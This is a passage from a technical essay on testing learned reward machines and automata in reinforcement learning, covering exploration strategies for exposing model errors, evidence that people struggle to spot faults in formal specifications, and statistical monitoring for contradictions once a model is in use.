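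Without a rival model, success depends on how the agent explores. Murjani and Patel calculated the chance that one attempt exposes a difference at the end of a corridor of depth 8. A random agent has a 1 in 256 chance. An agent that first retraces a route to one of the model's states and then acts at random, a standard method in software for learning automata, has about a 1 in 8 chance. For a 95% chance of success, the random agent needs about 770 attempts and the other agent needs 23. The designed sequence exposes the difference in one attempt. Retracing routes doesn't help in the two-action T-maze, where the agent reaches every state anyway.

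Taking a neglected action more often is not always better. In the cheating bandit, an agent that always pulls the neglected arm learns nothing, because it never pulls the other arm, which the secret sequence also requires.

When the agent finds a contradiction, the learner adds the episode to its data and infers a new model. In a random environment, the agent usually has to repeat the sequence first, unless the model gave the result a probability of zero. If the search finds no contradiction, that result covers only the rival models the tester considered and the sequences the agent tried. Some sequences may be too dangerous to test.

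### Whether people find faults by reading

The tester can also compare the learned machine with the intended task to find faults, such as a transition that rewards a second delivery when only the first should count. Researchers often assume that people will notice such faults. Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, in *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, call the automaton their method learns "human-interpretable". However, there seems to be no published study of whether people can find faults by reading a learned reward machine or RDP automaton.

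The closest evidence is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that change over time. The rules restricted a team's plans in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could follow them. They were right 45% of the time on average. Someone who always answered that every such plan would win would have scored about 50%, because that was true for half of the rule sets.

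Participants judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but they usually missed the fault when the rules allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better. Siu and colleagues found no significant difference between formulas, indented English text and decision trees, or between simpler and more complex rules. They also reviewed 25 papers that claimed such specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's authors.

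In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a teaching method in which people take part instead of only reading or listening. The paper's subtitle, "Still Tricky Logic", suggests that this did not solve the problem.

A three-state diagram is probably easier to read than these rules, and 49 of the 62 participants had little familiarity with formal methods. But a learned machine's states are harder to understand because nobody has named them. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a machine extracted from a recurrent network can reveal cycles in the agent's behaviour, but that its states remain hard to interpret. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that reducing such a machine to fewer states can also merge states with different meanings.

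The results of Siu and colleagues suggest that asking a reviewer whether a machine looks right is a poor test. It may be better for the reviewer to write down the expected rewards for a list of sequences before seeing the machine, and for a program to compare them with the machine's output. For the coffee task, the list should include two visits to the coffee machine before a delivery, a second visit to the office, and a second full delivery. Writing the rewards down first removes the temptation to agree with the diagram, though nobody seems to have tested this method on learned machines. It will still miss wrong labels and any sequence the reviewer did not think of.

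### Contradictions in use

Once the model is in use, every new episode tests it. If the machine is deterministic and the labels are right, a single unexpected reward proves it wrong. In a random environment, the owner has to compare observed frequencies with predicted ones. Suppose the model predicts that the office door opens 90% of the time after a ring, but it opens only 12 times in 20. If the model were right, 12 or fewer openings would occur about once in 2,400 sets of 20 attempts. But an owner who monitors 300 such probabilities would have about a 12% chance of seeing at least one equally unlikely result even if the model were correct. The owner therefore needs a stricter threshold for each probability as the number monitored grows.

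Parac and colleagues have their agent learn a new machine when its traces no longer seem to fit the current one. This is reasonable during training, but once the agent is in use, a person should examine the mismatch before the agent learns a new machine, because the cause could also be a broken sensor or a change in what the customer wants. If nobody supplies rewards after training, only the observations can reveal a mismatch.

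A low return is a less specific warning because it doesn't show whether the memory or the policy needs fixing. Across nine tasks in which Allchin's agents fell well short of the best possible success, a classifier that read the automaton state from the network beat its baseline by 3 to 65 percentage points. On one task, the network had stored the state clearly, yet the agent reached only 41% of the best possible success.

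Errors can also go unnoticed once the model is in use, because a trained agent usually tries fewer things than one that is still exploring. A robot whose model wrongly treats the bell as useless will never ring it, so it will never see the evidence against its model. A year without contradictions may therefore be only weak evidence that the model is right. The owner can run PEC with the trained policy to find out which rival models that year could have ruled out, and which action the robot would have to try, if it is safe, to rule out the rest.
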